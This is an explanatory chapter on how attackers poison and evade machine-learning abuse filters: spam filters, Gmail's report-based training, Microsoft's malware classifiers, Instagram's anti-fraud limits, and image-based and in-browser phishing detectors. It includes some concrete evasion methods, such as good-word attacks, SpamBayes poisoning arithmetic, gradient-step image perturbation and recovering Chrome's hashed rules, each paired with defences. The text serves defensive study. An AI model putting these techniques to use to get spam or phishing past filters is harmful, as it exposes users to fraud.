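Random dictionary words made a message look more like spam, because so many spammers had already tried them. The figures for attacks without test messages are the best results against each filter. The collection of text that produced the best result differed between filters, so a spammer without feedback would not know which one to use.

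Before the attack, the maximum entropy filter let through 31% less spam than the other filter at the same false-positive rate. But an attacker could fool it more easily by testing words against it, because it gave a few words very large negative weights. A comparison based only on past mail would therefore have favoured the more vulnerable filter.

Whether 69,000 test messages are worth sending depends on the size of the target. Lowd and Meek considered 100,000 test messages reasonable for getting 10 million messages past a large provider's filter, but thought even 10,000 might be too many if the filter protected only 1,000 accounts. The largest services therefore have the greatest need to limit testing.

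Lowd and Meek found that frequent retraining was the only effective remedy. Their attacks cut the amount of spam blocked by between 63% and more than 99%, depending on the filter and the word list. After retraining on mail that included disguised spam, both filters blocked about as much as before. However, the experiment covered only one round, in which the filters had already seen this kind of attack. Lowd and Meek could only hope that a company would retrain faster than spammers could find new words.

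### Poisoning SpamBayes

Retraining on recent mail gives spammers another way to attack the filter, because they send much of that mail. In 1993, Kearns and Li calculated limits on the error that an adversary can cause by controlling part of the training data. Virus Bulletin's *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (2006) reviewed the early tests on spam filters that followed, including one in which corrupted training data made the filter too likely to treat mail as spam.

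*Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, 2008) describes an attack on SpamBayes, a free filter that people had downloaded more than 700,000 times. The attacker sends messages full of words that occur in legitimate mail. The filter's owner correctly labels these messages as spam, and at the next retraining the filter learns that those words are signs of spam. It then starts blocking legitimate mail, until the user gives up and turns it off.

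SpamBayes first computes a score for each word w,

score(w) = s / (s + h),

where s is the share of spam messages that contain the word and h is the share of legitimate messages that do. Suppose the filter has learned from 5,000 messages of each kind, and "invoice" appears in 50 of the legitimate ones and five of the spam. Its score is 0.09, a strong sign of legitimate mail. If the attacker adds 101 spam messages that all contain "invoice", the score jumps to 0.68. A very common word, found in 2,000 legitimate messages and 1,000 spam messages, would barely move, from 0.33 to 0.35. The attack works because most words are rare, so a hundred messages are enough to outweigh what the filter knew about them.

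Nelson and colleagues tested the attack on a public collection of email, with 10,000 messages in the training set. Each attack message contained 90,000 words from Usenet, an early system of online discussion groups. With 101 such messages, or 1% of the training mail, the filter misclassified 36% of legitimate messages. The attack was less subtle than it sounds, because the messages were so long. Twice as many of them contained 6.4 times as much text as all the original mail combined. A limit on the length of training messages would have made this version harder to carry out.

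A second attack aimed to block one particular message, such as a competitor's bid for a contract. The attacker filled his spam with words likely to appear in that message. Even when he guessed 30% of its words, 300 attack messages changed the target's classification in 60% of cases, although the researchers tested only 20 targets.

The more successful of the two defences Nelson and colleagues tried was "reject on negative impact". It trains a small filter with and without each new message, compares the two versions on 50 test messages, and discards the new message if it does too much damage. An attack message containing a whole dictionary reduced the number of legitimate messages classified correctly by at least 6.8 on average, and an ordinary spam message reduced it by at most 4.4. A threshold between these values caught every attack message and discarded no ordinary spam. The defence failed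 against the targeted attack because the damage appears only when the bid arrives, and no such bid is among the test messages. It also requires ten small training runs for every message, which is more practical for a single organisation than for a provider handling billions of messages.

The other defence recalculated the thresholds after each retraining, on the theory that the attack raises all scores without changing their order much. The filter no longer marked any legitimate mail as spam, but it marked almost all spam as "unsure", so users would still have had to sort it themselves.

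### Attempts on Gmail and Microsoft

The attackers in the SpamBayes study could add only messages labelled as spam. Nelson and colleagues expected attackers who could also add messages labelled as legitimate to be more dangerous, because they could teach the filter to accept spam. Gmail users supply such labels when they report a message as "not spam", and spammers who control enough Gmail accounts can do the same.

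Bursztein counted at least four large-scale attempts to poison Gmail's spam filter between the end of November 2017 and early 2018. He says some of the most advanced spammer groups regularly report huge amounts of spam as legitimate. He gives no total for these false reports and does not say whether any of the attempts changed what reached people's inboxes.

He recommends three defences. The first is to limit how much any one user or network address can contribute to the training data. Suppose a spammer has 1,000 accounts and sends 500 false reports from each. If the company counts only five reports per account, only 5,000 of the 500,000 reports count, and the spammer would need 100,000 accounts to restore the original effect. Detecting fake accounts therefore also protects the spam filter.

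The second defence is to compare each new model with the previous one before using it. Besides the silent comparison on live traffic, a company can try the new model on a fraction of users or run it on old data. These tests would reveal a sudden change in what the model accepts, but a patient attacker might shift the model slightly at each retraining, so it makes sense to compare it with a much older version too. The third defence is a fixed "golden" set of known attacks and normal messages, which every new model has to classify correctly. This catches a model that has started to misclassify messages in the set, but like the SpamBayes defence, it can miss an attack on a kind of message that nobody thought to include.

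Microsoft encountered a different kind of poisoning in the training data for its malware classifiers. In a 2018 talk at the Black Hat security conference, Parikh, Stewart and Treit described how attackers used fake traffic to build a good reputation for a digital certificate, which identifies a program's publisher. If the classifiers had learned to trust the certificate, malware that carried it would have looked safer. The attack was discovered because the classifiers could not classify an unusually large share of traffic from Windows 8 computers.

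The attackers had correctly guessed that time, amount of traffic and certificate were among the main features. Microsoft's team built complementary models with additional features, used them to recognise the fake traffic, and removed it from the training data. The team's comparison of results with and without these models covers February to May 2017. The attack may have begun earlier, because the chart of unclassified traffic includes 29 February, so it probably shows data from 2016. The talk gives no estimate of how much malware benefited.

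Parikh and colleagues also tested a model that combines the outputs of many classifiers. When they added ten classifiers with random outputs, the share of malware the model detected fell only from 96.2% to 95.8%, and the false-positive rate rose from 0.87% to 0.91%. Random noise is a mild test, because an attacker would push every output in the same direction. They report that the model also withstood the compromise of one component classifier, which is closer to a real attack. If an attacker compromised several at once, the protection would depend on how different their features are.

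### Reading disguised words

None of these defences helps a filter recognise a disguised word. Spammers misspell words, insert invisible characters, and replace letters with lookalikes from other alphabets, as people also do to get insults past comment filters. Many language models first split text into pieces from a fixed vocabulary. A misspelt word is split into different pieces from the correctly spelt one, so the model loses much of what it learned about the word.

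*RETVec* (Bursztein, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes a text encoder that Google built to handle disguised text. The encoder has no vocabulary. It takes the number that the Unicode standard assigns to each character and writes it in binary with 24 digits. The letter "a", for example, is 97, or 1100001 with zeros filling the remaining places. RETVec takes up to 16 characters per word, so each word becomes a row of 384 zeros and ones. A small neural network with 230,000 parameters then compresses this row into 256 numbers, which the spam classifier takes as input.

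The researchers trained the network on 88.8 million distinct words from 157 languages, plus 10% more random strings. They made 20 copies of each and altered 16 of them by deleting, inserting, replacing or swapping up to a quarter of the characters. During training, the network always received two versions of the same word and learned to give them similar numbers, and to give different words different numbers. A word with a lookalike letter should therefore get numbers close to the original's, just as a word with a typing error would.

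To test this, Bursztein and colleagues trained the same small language model with different encoders to sort news articles by topic, then attacked each version with three programs that alter characters until the model's answer changes. The attacks succeeded 71% of the time against SentencePiece, a widely used encoder with a fixed vocabulary, and 45% of the time against RETVec. A version of RETVec without the neural network did almost as well, at 46%, so nearly all the benefit in this test came from RETVec's character representation. The network made more difference when the researchers added random typing errors. A 45% success rate is still a serious threat, but the programs could test as many variants as they needed, which Gmail tries to prevent.

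The researchers also replaced SentencePiece with RETVec in one of the models in Gmail's spam filter. On Google's internal test data, with the false-positive rate fixed at 0.80%, recall rose by about 0.51 percentage points, and the model caught 38% of the spam it had previously missed. These figures imply that the model now missed about 83 of every 10,000 spam messages, down from about 134.

Google (2023) publicly described the result as an improvement in the spam detection rate "over the baseline by 38%". The wording suggests that Gmail now caught 38% more spam, which is impossible if its filter already caught more than about 72%. The 38% is still meaningful, and is arguably the figure that matters most to spammers, who earn money only from messages that arrive.

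In the announcement, Google also reports a 19.4% drop in the false-positive rate and an 83% reduction in the model's use of its specialised AI chips. Google does not give the original false-positive rate, so outsiders cannot work out how many fewer legitimate messages were marked as spam. The 19.4% figure must come from a different comparison from the one in the paper, which held the false-positive rate constant.

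RETVec makes disguised words readable, but the attacks of 2004 and 2005 used innocent words that were spelt correctly, so Gmail needs other evidence to detect them. Bursztein's overview mentions several kinds of classifier and a system that tracks senders' reputations, so that a message has to get past all of them.

### What Google reports about Gmail now

In December 2024, Google's *Email scams surge over the holiday* introduced a large language model trained on phishing, malware and spam. According to Google, the model blocks 20% more spam than before and reviews 1,000 times as much user-reported spam each day. 9to5Google (2024) reported that a second model "acts like a supervisor" for the existing defences and weighs hundreds of signals when they flag a risky message. Reviewing more spam reports could help against people who falsely report innocent senders, but not necessarily against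 the attackers of 2017, who reported spam as legitimate.

Google added that users had reported 35% fewer scams in their inboxes during the first month of the holiday season than a year earlier. Like Meta's prevalence estimates, this figure concerns abuse that got through the defences. But it misses scams that fooled their recipients, and it would also fall if users reported scams less often.

Google's best-known figure has hardly changed in years. In September 2025, Google's *Gmail's protections are strong and effective* (2025) denied rumours that the company had sent all users an urgent security warning, and put the share of phishing and malware attempts that Gmail blocks at more than 99.9%. An older ITPro article, *Google claims to block 99.9% of phishing attacks using machine learning*, gives the same number, but as a share of the phishing attempts that Gmail "detects". If Google calculates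 it that way, the figure leaves out attempts that nobody noticed, as Meta's 99.90% figure for fake accounts does.

Such a high percentage also hides large changes. A rise from 99.90% to 99.95% would halve the number of attacks that reach users, but Google could describe both rates as "more than 99.9%". Absolute numbers show the scale better. Google's undated product page *Email that keeps your private information safe* claims that Gmail blocks nearly 10 million spam messages a minute, or about 14 billion a day. *Gmail bloquea 100 millones de intentos de phishing diarios* (Ramírez, October 2026), based on an interview with Laurie Richardson, Google's vice-president for trust and safety, reports that Gmail blocks 100 million phishing attempts a day. If those are 99.9% of all attempts, about 100,000 phishing messages still reach inboxes every day.

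## Instagram's experiment: blocking at once or removing later

Bursztein advises platforms to give attackers little feedback and to delay it. In 2017, researchers at the University of California, San Diego, and Facebook measured the effect of a delay on businesses that sold likes and followers on Instagram. *Following Their Footsteps* (DeKoven, Pottinger and colleagues, 2018) compares how these businesses reacted when Instagram blocked their actions at once and when it undid them a day later.

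### Services that borrow their customers' accounts

Companies may pay popular Instagram users thousands of dollars for a post, so some people buy help to become popular. The five services in the study used real accounts rather than fake ones, which Instagram finds fairly easily. Customers handed over their passwords, and the services logged in as them to like photos or follow people, which Instagram's terms forbid.

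The check on who controls an account in Facebook's layered defence would reveal little wrong in these cases, because the owner is real and willingly shared the password. Closing the account would also stop the owner from posting their own photos. Instagram therefore had to act against individual likes and follows.

Three of the services relied on reciprocity. They followed strangers and liked their photos in the hope that some would do the same in return. The other two ran what DeKoven and colleagues call collusion networks, in which customers' accounts exchanged likes and follows with each other.

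To observe the services, the researchers signed up more than 150 honeypot accounts, created and used only as bait. Most contained only photos of dogs, cats, lizards or food, while about one in ten also had a name, a biography and a profile picture. Another 50 accounts that were not signed up received no likes or follows, so the researchers could attribute all activity on the honeypot accounts to the services.

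Following people to get follows back worked surprisingly well. The sparse accounts got a follow back for 10% to 13% of the follows they sent, and the fuller accounts for 12% to 16%. The services improved their chances by choosing people who followed many accounts but had few followers.

The researchers also used the honeypots as ground truth for finding the services' other customers. They combined network addresses and other traces of the services' activity with Instagram's own signals, and applied them to 90 days of data from late 2017. They could not check whether they had found every customer, so the numbers below are minimums.

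| Service | Method | Customers in 90 days | Estimated monthly revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two franchises of one company | Reciprocity, from $0.34 a day | 121,661 | $195,000 to $224,000 |
| Premium service | Reciprocity, $99 a month | 11,959 | $299,000 |
| Large exchange | Free, with paid extras | 1,008,127 | $881,000 to $901,000 |

The researchers could not tell the two franchises' actions apart, so they counted them as one service. They left out the fifth, a smaller exchange, because Instagram's existing defences were already containing it.

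The three rows add up to about $1.4 million a month. DeKoven and colleagues estimated this from the services' prices and their customers' activity, without seeing the services' financial records. For example, the exchange gave free users at most 160 likes an hour, so the researchers assumed that anyone who received more had paid. Only about 5% of its customers paid for anything. The table excludes a one-time $15 fee that about 24,420 customers paid to stop the exchange from using their accounts to like and follow others.

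Between 69% and 89% of each service's revenue came from repeat customers, so the services had a strong reason to respond when customers complained.

### The design of the test

The researchers set a daily limit on likes and follows per account and acted only on any beyond it. The limit depended on the action's source network, a group of internet addresses run by one operator. The services used only a few such networks.

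Where ordinary people used the same network, the researchers set the limit at the 99th percentile of daily activity among accounts unconnected with the services. Suppose 99% of those accounts follow at most 40 people a day. If a service follows 100 people from a customer's account, Instagram cancels 60 of the follows. At most 1% of ordinary accounts exceed the limit, and they too lose only the excess, so a user who follows 45 people loses five follows. Where a network carried no ordinary traffic, the researchers used a much stricter limit, the 25th percentile of the services' own activity.

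They fixed the limits before each test began. If they had recalculated the limits daily, a service could have shifted them by changing its own behaviour, which is a form of poisoning.

The researchers then divided Instagram accounts into ten equal groups, or bins. In one group, Instagram immediately blocked likes and follows above the limit. In another, it allowed the follows and removed them a day later. It took no action in a third group, the control, so that the researchers could detect any change in the services' behaviour unrelated to enforcement. Instagram could not apply delayed removal to likes, so the comparison of the two methods covers only follows.

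This test ran for six weeks and affected at most a fifth of each service's customers. A business might not bother to respond to a problem that small, a concern Xu and colleagues also raised about experiments with abuse detection. The researchers therefore ran a second test on 90% of the services' accounts, using delayed removal for about a week and then blocking for a week. The remaining 10% served as the control.

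### How the services reacted

When Instagram blocked follows, the services almost immediately cut them to just below the limit, then kept testing to find the limit. The services reacted so similarly that DeKoven and colleagues concluded that software was responsible. They also found that one service's code, which was openly available, could detect a block. This explains why the services reacted to a test on a tenth of the customers, since a program can check every account without anyone deciding that the problem is serious.

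None of the services reacted to delayed removal during the six weeks. They kept sending follows above the limit, and Instagram kept removing them the next day.

Blocking likes produced a slower response. Only the large exchange reacted during the test, and it took three weeks, perhaps because it first had to write software to detect blocked likes. Likes were probably its main source of income, so it had the most to lose. An immediate block therefore helps only attackers who check for it.

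The second test gave much the same result. The premium service did not change its behaviour during the week of delayed removal, although the measure now covered nine in ten of its customers. It reduced its follows to the limit once Instagram switched to blocking. A week gives customers little time to notice missing follows and complain, so the delayed-removal result is weaker evidence than the test's size suggests.

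Both methods cancelled only the follows above the limit, so they eventually left the same number in place. Delayed removal had the advantage that the services did not learn the limit and adjust to it.

### The following months

Instagram kept blocking likes and removing follows after a delay for several months after the tests. All the services eventually sent their likes through other networks, where the researchers' limits did not apply. One service used a large collection of proxies, computers that pass on traffic so that it seems to come from many places.

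The franchises, however, eventually moved their follows back to the network where Instagram was removing them after a delay. They probably either did not know that the follows were disappearing or did not consider it a problem.

The large exchange stopped accepting payments after a few months and listed everything it sold as "out of stock". DeKoven and colleagues attribute this to its failure to find a lasting way around the blocks. They conclude that delayed removal is the better long-term strategy, but blocking apparently stopped the sales of an exchange that had earned nearly two thirds of the estimated revenue. A block that forces a seller to look for new networks makes each like more expensive, and some sellers can't afford that. The evidence from these months is less reliable than the evidence from the tests, because Instagram blocked likes but removed follows later, and no group received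 delayed removal of likes for comparison.

One of the franchises later gave up its bots and became a blog about social media marketing, according to *1001 Followers in 20 Days*, an article on Instagram automation. Its decision may have been unrelated to the experiment.

### Why an immediate block helps the attacker

When Instagram blocks an action immediately, the service knows which action failed, from which account and network, and how many had succeeded before it. After a few attempts it can work out the limit, much as Lowd and Meek's spammers worked out which words a filter treated as signs of legitimate email. If Instagram instead removes the follow a day later, the service has to check which follows are missing and distinguish Instagram's removals from follows that disappeared for other reasons. DeKoven and colleagues say this increases the "debug time" an attacker needs. If finding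 the limit takes ten attempts, for example, waiting a day for each result instead of a second extends the search from ten seconds to ten days.

Delayed removal works only as long as services don't check for it, and nothing prevents them from checking. Complaints from customers are the most likely reason for them to start, and DeKoven and colleagues saw customers complain loudly to the services about some of the measures. Any seller who read the study also learned what to look for. Its results are from 2017, so they cannot show whether the method still works.

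Another possible reason the reciprocity services did not react is that they could still gain followers for their customers. They followed strangers to attract their attention, and each stranger had a day to follow back before Instagram removed the original follow. The measure did not target the return follows, which came from ordinary accounts. These services also offered to unfollow people automatically, so that customers could keep their new followers while following fewer people themselves. Instagram may have been doing part of this work for them. DeKoven and colleagues write that customers lost out, but they do not report how many of the return follows survived.

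The large exchange is a better test because its customers wanted the follows themselves, and these disappeared after a day. The exchange did not react either, but it may have paid less attention to follows because they made up only about 35% of its actions, compared with 63% for likes.

The researchers received only a handful of complaints from people whose genuine actions they had cancelled, and corrected those cases by hand. But someone whose follow disappears overnight may never notice, so the number of complaints is a poor measure of the number of mistakes.

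In November 2018, a few weeks after the study appeared, Instagram publicly announced that it would start removing fake likes, follows and comments, in a statement quoted in Paper's *Instagram Is Cracking Down on Fake Followers* (2018). SiliconANGLE's *Instagram deploys machine learning tools to target fake likes and follows* (2018) reports that the company blamed outside apps that people used to grow their audience. According to AFP's *Instagram ousting fake followers* (2018), users could cut off such an app by changing their password, and those who kept using one might see their "experience impacted".

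Customers keep paying for follows when Instagram removes them secretly, but would learn from a public warning that they may be wasting their money. Instagram could combine the two approaches by announcing that it deletes purchased follows while keeping the limit and the timing secret.

### When delay does too much harm

A terrorist video may reach most of its audience within a day, while a fake follow does little damage in that time. *Delayed takedown of illegal content on social media makes moderation ineffective* (2025), by Truong, Kim and colleagues, examines this problem by simulating about 10,000 accounts connected like real Twitter users. Each simulated user writes posts or shares posts from their feed, preferring recent and popular ones. About one post in 100 is illegal. Each illegal post has the same chance of removal at every step, and the researchers varied this chance to produce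 different average delays.

Removing illegal posts after an average delay of under nine hours cut the number in circulation, their views and the number of people they reached by about 95% or more. With an average delay of a day, views and reach fell by only about 60%. After more than 46 days, removal made no difference. In an earlier model of viral misinformation, which Truong and colleagues cite, removal lost its effect even faster. Removal within 30 minutes cut the amount in circulation by 93.8%, and removal after four hours cut it by 55.6%.

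The 60% figure does not apply directly to a policy of waiting one day. In the simulation, with an average delay of a day, half the illegal posts are gone after about 17 hours, while a few remain for much longer. If a platform waited exactly a day, every illegal post would circulate for 24 hours and none would remain after that. In the simulation, illegal posts are also no more attractive than legal ones, and the people who post them do not react to removal. DeKoven and colleagues measured this reaction but not the harm the extra day did to other users, and a platform needs both figures to decide whether to wait.

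Actual delays are often much longer than a day. Truong and colleagues analysed the reasons that platforms gave in an EU database for removing illegal posts in 2024. They estimated that half the posts were gone after four days on TikTok, 21 on Facebook and 60 on Instagram. These estimates are rough, and another way of fitting the same data gives 340 days for Instagram. Platforms report that they usually act within 24 hours of a complaint, so most of the delay comes before anyone has reported the post. A legal deadline that starts with the complaint cannot shorten that earlier delay, and a very short deadline may lead to more mistakes. If a platform finds an illegal post early but waits a day to remove it, the post stays up during the hours when removal would help most.

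Delayed removal therefore suits abuse that does little harm in the meantime and that the platform can undo, especially when a seller can apply what it learns from one account to thousands of others. Purchased followers fit this description, and likes probably would if Instagram could remove them later. Speed matters more when removal cannot undo the damage, as when a phishing message has already captured a password, or when the abuse spreads. Stein and colleagues saw chain letters grow to between 1% and 5% of all communication on Facebook within minutes.

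A platform can sometimes stop the harm at once and still hide its response, as Facebook did by hiding phishing messages from everyone except the phisher. This works if the attacker cannot see what the victim sees. But an exchange has access to the accounts on both sides of a follow, so it could easily notice if the follow never arrived.

### Changing the response

Scraping, the automated copying of users' data, must also be stopped quickly, because a platform can't take the data back. Meta used visible responses against it but changed them when they stopped working. *Predictive Response Optimization* (Wilson, Goh and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that chooses among responses such as showing a CAPTCHA, logging the account out or disabling it temporarily. For each suspicious account, it predicts how much scraping would follow each response and how much legitimate use Meta would lose,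 then picks the response that best balances the two. It also tries other responses occasionally, and Meta retrains it daily on the results.

In a two-week trial on Instagram, accounts handled by this system did 59% less scraping than accounts handled by a simple rule, which disabled those with high scores and left the rest alone. On Facebook, where the existing rules were more sophisticated, the improvement was only 4.5%.

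In the spring of 2023, Meta added a warning that suspected scrapers on Instagram had to acknowledge before they could continue. Over two weeks, scraping fell by 15% compared with a control group of about 800,000 accounts, with no measurable effect on how long people used Instagram. The system chose the warning 13% of the time, but only 4% of the time a month later, because some scrapers had learned to get past it and resumed almost immediately. The system switched to other responses without engineers having to rewrite the rules. Total scraping fell by another 24% over that month, but this comparison had no control group, and Meta was extending the warning to more accounts at the time.

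A visible response can be useful for a few weeks if the platform has other responses ready. However, Wilson and colleagues' system predicts only how a response affects the account that receives it. If a scraper learns from one blocked account how to protect a thousand more, the system does not count that against the block. It would therefore tend to underestimate the value of a response that attackers do not notice.

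## Phishing pages: what real attackers do to evade a classifier

A phisher has less freedom to change an attack than a spammer, who can rewrite a message completely and still sell the same pills. People type in their passwords only if the page looks like their bank's, so some detectors work from a picture of the page. Apruzzese and colleagues searched the logs of one such detector, a commercial product, for the gradient-based attacks that researchers often study, but found tricks that take less effort.

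### How an image-based detector works

The detector takes a screenshot and passes it to several image classifiers. One recognises logos, another compares the page with the genuine version, and a third detects forms. If a page shows a bank's logo, resembles the bank's login page and includes a password field, but its address doesn't belong to the bank, it is probably phishing.

The detector combines the results into a score and uses it to block or allow the page. When the score is inconclusive, the page goes to human analysts, whose decisions help improve the classifiers. A phisher sees almost none of this process. To learn the outcome, they would have to subscribe to the company's product, open their own page and wait to see whether it appeared on the list of blocked sites.

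### How a gradient-based attack would work

To a classifier, a screenshot is a long list of numbers that give the brightness of each pixel. The gradient describes how much the model's error would grow if each number rose slightly. Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses*, explain a well-known attack that repeats one small step:

next image = clip(current image + α × sign(gradient)).

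Here α is the step size, and "sign" means that only the direction of the gradient counts. "Clip" keeps each pixel within a fixed limit of its original value. Suppose a pixel has a brightness of 200, the step is 1 and the limit is 3. If more brightness increases the model's error, the attack moves the pixel to 201, 202 and then 203, and leaves it there. Nobody would notice the difference, but a million such changes, all chosen to increase the model's error, can change its output from "phishing" to "legitimate".

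An attacker needs the complete model to compute the gradient exactly. Without it, they can estimate the gradient by submitting many slightly different images and comparing the scores. If they see only the final decision, they can still search by trial and error for an image that evades the classifier. The attacker must then turn the altered image back into a working web page, because the detector takes its own screenshot.

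### What phishers changed in July 2022

Apruzzese and colleagues studied pages connected with the 40 websites that phishers targeted most often. In July 2022 the detector gave uncertain results for 9,174 of these pages. Two of the researchers went through about 4,600 screenshots before they had found 100 pages that could be deliberate evasions. Most of the uncertain results therefore had nothing to do with evasion and came from pages that differed from the training data, for example because a company had a new logo or, like Netflix, kept changing its background.

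| Change to the page | Pages |
|---|---|
| Altered company name in the logo | 25 |
| Blurred logo | 23 |
| Cropping | 20 |
| No company name | 16 |
| No logo | 13 |
| Different logo | 12 |
| Stretched logo | 11 |
| Duplicate forms or a grid of images | 10 |
| Patterned background | 8 |
| Disguised login words | 6 |
| Masking | 3 |

The counts add up to 147 because some pages combined several changes. Many of the changes stop software from reading the company's name in the image, a tactic phishers have used for decades. Six pages had neither a logo nor a company name, so the detector had no brand to recognise.

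None of the 100 pages showed signs that the attacker had used gradients. The researchers also searched a public database of more than 1,600 reports of AI failures and found two results for "evasion" and six for "adversarial machine learning". These low counts are only weak evidence that such attacks are rare, because evasions that go unnoticed are not reported.

### Whether real attackers use gradients

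The researchers' method of choosing pages could have missed the attacks they were looking for. If a phisher computes a good evasion, the detector confidently passes the page and the analysts never see it, so the search would mostly have found attacks that only partly worked. The researchers also chose the 100 pages by eye, even though gradient-based attacks are designed to be invisible. A better sample would include pages that the detector passed and victims later reported.

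There may also be errors in the other direction. Some of the 100 phishers may not have been trying to fool a classifier, since a blurred logo can be a deliberate evasion or just a bad copy.

The title *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* overstates what the logs show. Apruzzese and colleagues admit that they cannot prove how an attacker made a page, since calculation and guesswork might produce the same image, and they end the paper by conceding that real attackers may compute gradients. The logs do show that attackers use simple changes and that some of these changes confuse a commercial detector.

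The economic argument can also be made without the logs. In a discussion of malware detectors on Twitter in July 2022, Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, argued that computing the change needed to evade a detector takes little effort compared with building a tool that produces many different attacks with no recognisable trace in common. He bet that Sophos would block most of the published attacks within hours if someone used them on a large scale, forcing the attacker to rewrite the tool.

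Battista Biggio, a leading researcher on such attacks, replied that the research still helps make attacks more expensive and shows that models do not learn what their makers expect. Apruzzese and colleagues think both men are partly right but have different attackers in mind. Sophos worries first about attacks on thousands of customers, while many academic papers assume a single careful opponent. A phisher who wants one finance director's password needs only one good page, so the defender has no pattern to find.

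### The contest of 2021

CUJO AI's *MLSEC 2021 Anti-phishing Evasion Track* (2021) is the organisers' account of a public contest in which attackers could test detectors freely. Contestants received ten phishing pages and had to change the pages' code so that seven detectors rated them as legitimate, while the pages looked exactly the same in a browser. Each detector returned a probability of phishing, and contestants earned one point per detector for each page rated below 0.1, up to a maximum of 70. If teams tied, the one with fewer queries to the detectors won.

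Nine teams took part over 42 days, and four of them scored 70. Apruzzese and colleagues obtained the dates of their submissions.

| Place | Queries | First submission | Last submission |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 320 | Day 31 | Day 42 |
| Second | 343 | Day 31 | Day 41 |
| Third | 608 | Day 5 | Day 12 |
| Fourth | 9,982 | Day 17 | Day 42 |

Researchers often measure the effort of an attack by the number of queries, and by that measure the winners were the most efficient. But the third team was one man, Ryan Reeves, who finished in 12 days. The winners were two people from the security company Kaspersky, who needed until the last day. If they worked on it throughout, that was 84 person-days, seven times Reeves's total. (Apruzzese and colleagues write "8x", which does not match their figures.) Nobody recorded the hours, so the comparison is rough.

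The rules explain much of the difference. Once Reeves had a perfect score, everyone else could see on the public leaderboard that they needed fewer than 608 queries to beat him. The Kaspersky team had considered copying the model first, but dropped the idea because it takes many queries and the leaders had used few. They relied instead on their knowledge of how web pages work. The fourth team's queries were probably automatic and took little human effort. Sending many queries didn't guarantee success either, since the team in last place sent 110,222 and scored three points.

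Query counts still matter because a defender can see and limit queries, but can't see how much thought an attacker puts into them. A platform should notice 9,982 test pages from one source more easily than 320 spread over several weeks. The contest set no limit on queries and returned an exact score every time, conditions that real phishers rarely get. Bursztein advises platforms never to give that kind of feedback.

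The result was also less general than it would have been with seven independent detectors, because CUJO AI built these as a series. Each version restricted the range of more features than the one before, so a trick that beat the hardest version was likely to beat the others. All seven analysed the page's code, not its appearance. The published solutions disguised the code and surrounded it with harmless text without changing how the page looked in a browser, so they would not have affected an image-based detector.

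A contest for malware detectors the year before had a similar outcome. The best defence stopped 77% of the malware that contestants submitted, but the winning attackers got all 50 of their programs past every detector by hiding each one inside another program. The 77% reflects the average contestant, so a company that faces one very good attacker could fare much worse.

### What academic tests measure

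Apruzzese and colleagues compared their cases with 88 academic papers they had selected for review from 1,549. About half dealt with evasion, 63% used images as test data, and 89% considered only neural networks, although companies also use decision trees and other simpler models. Only 5% tested malware, phishing or intrusion detection.

In nearly 80% of the papers, the attack targeted a single model without the processing that surrounds it in a real product. None of the attacks on real systems targeted an "invisible" one like Facebook's. The success rates in this research often come from attacks on one image classifier that answers every query, so they do not predict how a phisher would fare against a commercial detector.

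The results are also hard to compare. Researchers call an attack "black-box" if the attacker has little or no knowledge of the model, but they disagree on what that allows. One paper in the review rules out any access to similar data, while another gives the attacker already trained models for the same task. The second attacker can test attacks on those models first, so a higher success rate may be due to this access rather than a better method.

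Although 57% of the papers measured the resources required in some way, they often left out the attacker's time and expertise, which varied widely in the contest. One encouraging trend in the review is that the share of papers publishing their code rose from about a quarter in 2019 to about two thirds in 2021.

Eykholt and colleagues use an attack on a hospital's security system to show how much an academic test can assume. The system looks for staff who open patients' records without a good reason. The attacker is a doctor or nurse who somehow has full access to the model and knows at least part of the hospital's access log. Knowing 30% of one week's log would mean knowing about 24,700 requests, but a doctor who sees 20 patients a day would observe only 140 requests in that week. Anyone who could get the model and the log would probably work in the IT department and could bypass the system.

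*SpacePhish* (Apruzzese, Conti and Yuan, 2022) tested more realistic attacks, using simple changes that a phisher could really make, and these reduced detectors' performance by 3% to 10%. The detectors in the contest were totally defeated, but even this much smaller drop would benefit a phisher who sends millions of messages. The paper calls some detectors immune to its most realistic attacks because the drop was not statistically significant (p = 0.22), but the test could have missed a small effect.

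### The filter inside Chrome

Full access to a model is a realistic assumption when the model runs on the attacker's own computer. Google built a phishing filter into the Chrome browser, where it could examine pages directly and help block them before they did harm. Liang, Su and colleagues reverse-engineered this filter in *Cracking Classifiers for Evasion* in 2016, when Chrome had more than a billion users.

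Chrome first checked the address against a list of known phishing sites. If it was not on the list, the filter applied 2,130 rules to the page's address, structure and words. Each rule had a weight, and the filter added up the weights of the rules that matched, adjusted for how strongly they matched. It then converted the total L into a score between 0 and 1:

score = e^L / (1 + e^L).

If a page scored 0.5 or above, Chrome asked Google's servers to check it, and blocked it if they confirmed the suspicion. Chrome displayed lower-scoring pages without asking, so a phisher who got past the small filter in the browser could avoid the more powerful checks at Google.

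Google had stored the words and addresses in the rules as hashes, which can't be directly turned back into text. But anyone can hash a guess and see whether it matches. Liang and colleagues did this with lists of common words and known addresses, and fully recovered 84.8% of the rules, most of them within hours.

They then collected 100 recent phishing pages and got every one past the filter, either by adding features that the rules treated as legitimate or by removing suspicious ones. Adding six phrases to an imitation of Chase Bank's login page cut its score from 0.9986 to 0.2784. L fell from about 6.6 to −1.0, so each phrase lowered it by about 1.3 on average.

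This is the "good word" attack that Lowd and Meek had tried on spam filters, but it did not require thousands of test messages, because Chrome's users had the filter's weights on their own machines and could test pages without sending Google anything. Google's developers had argued that a phisher could not disguise a page from their server-side classifier and still keep it useful and convincing. Liang and colleagues replied that a phisher who knew the browser filter's rules could add words that visitors would not see.

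The Chrome study also makes the dispute about gradients look less clear-cut. When a rule depends on a single feature, the rule's weight is the gradient, which is how much L changes when that feature changes. An attacker who only reads the weights, sorts them and adds the phrases with the most negative ones is still following the gradient.

Google later added a neural network that classifies pages by their appearance. In 2023, Miao, Feng and colleagues attacked it with a full gradient-based method in *A Good Fishman Knows All the Angles*. Chrome shrank each screenshot to 48 by 48 pixels before passing it to the network, so each pixel represented about 900 on an ordinary screen. The researchers extracted the network from the browser and rebuilt it so that they could compute gradients. They changed the small image until the network accepted it, favouring pixels that people were unlikely to notice.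 Then they worked out which changes to the full-size page would produce that small image.

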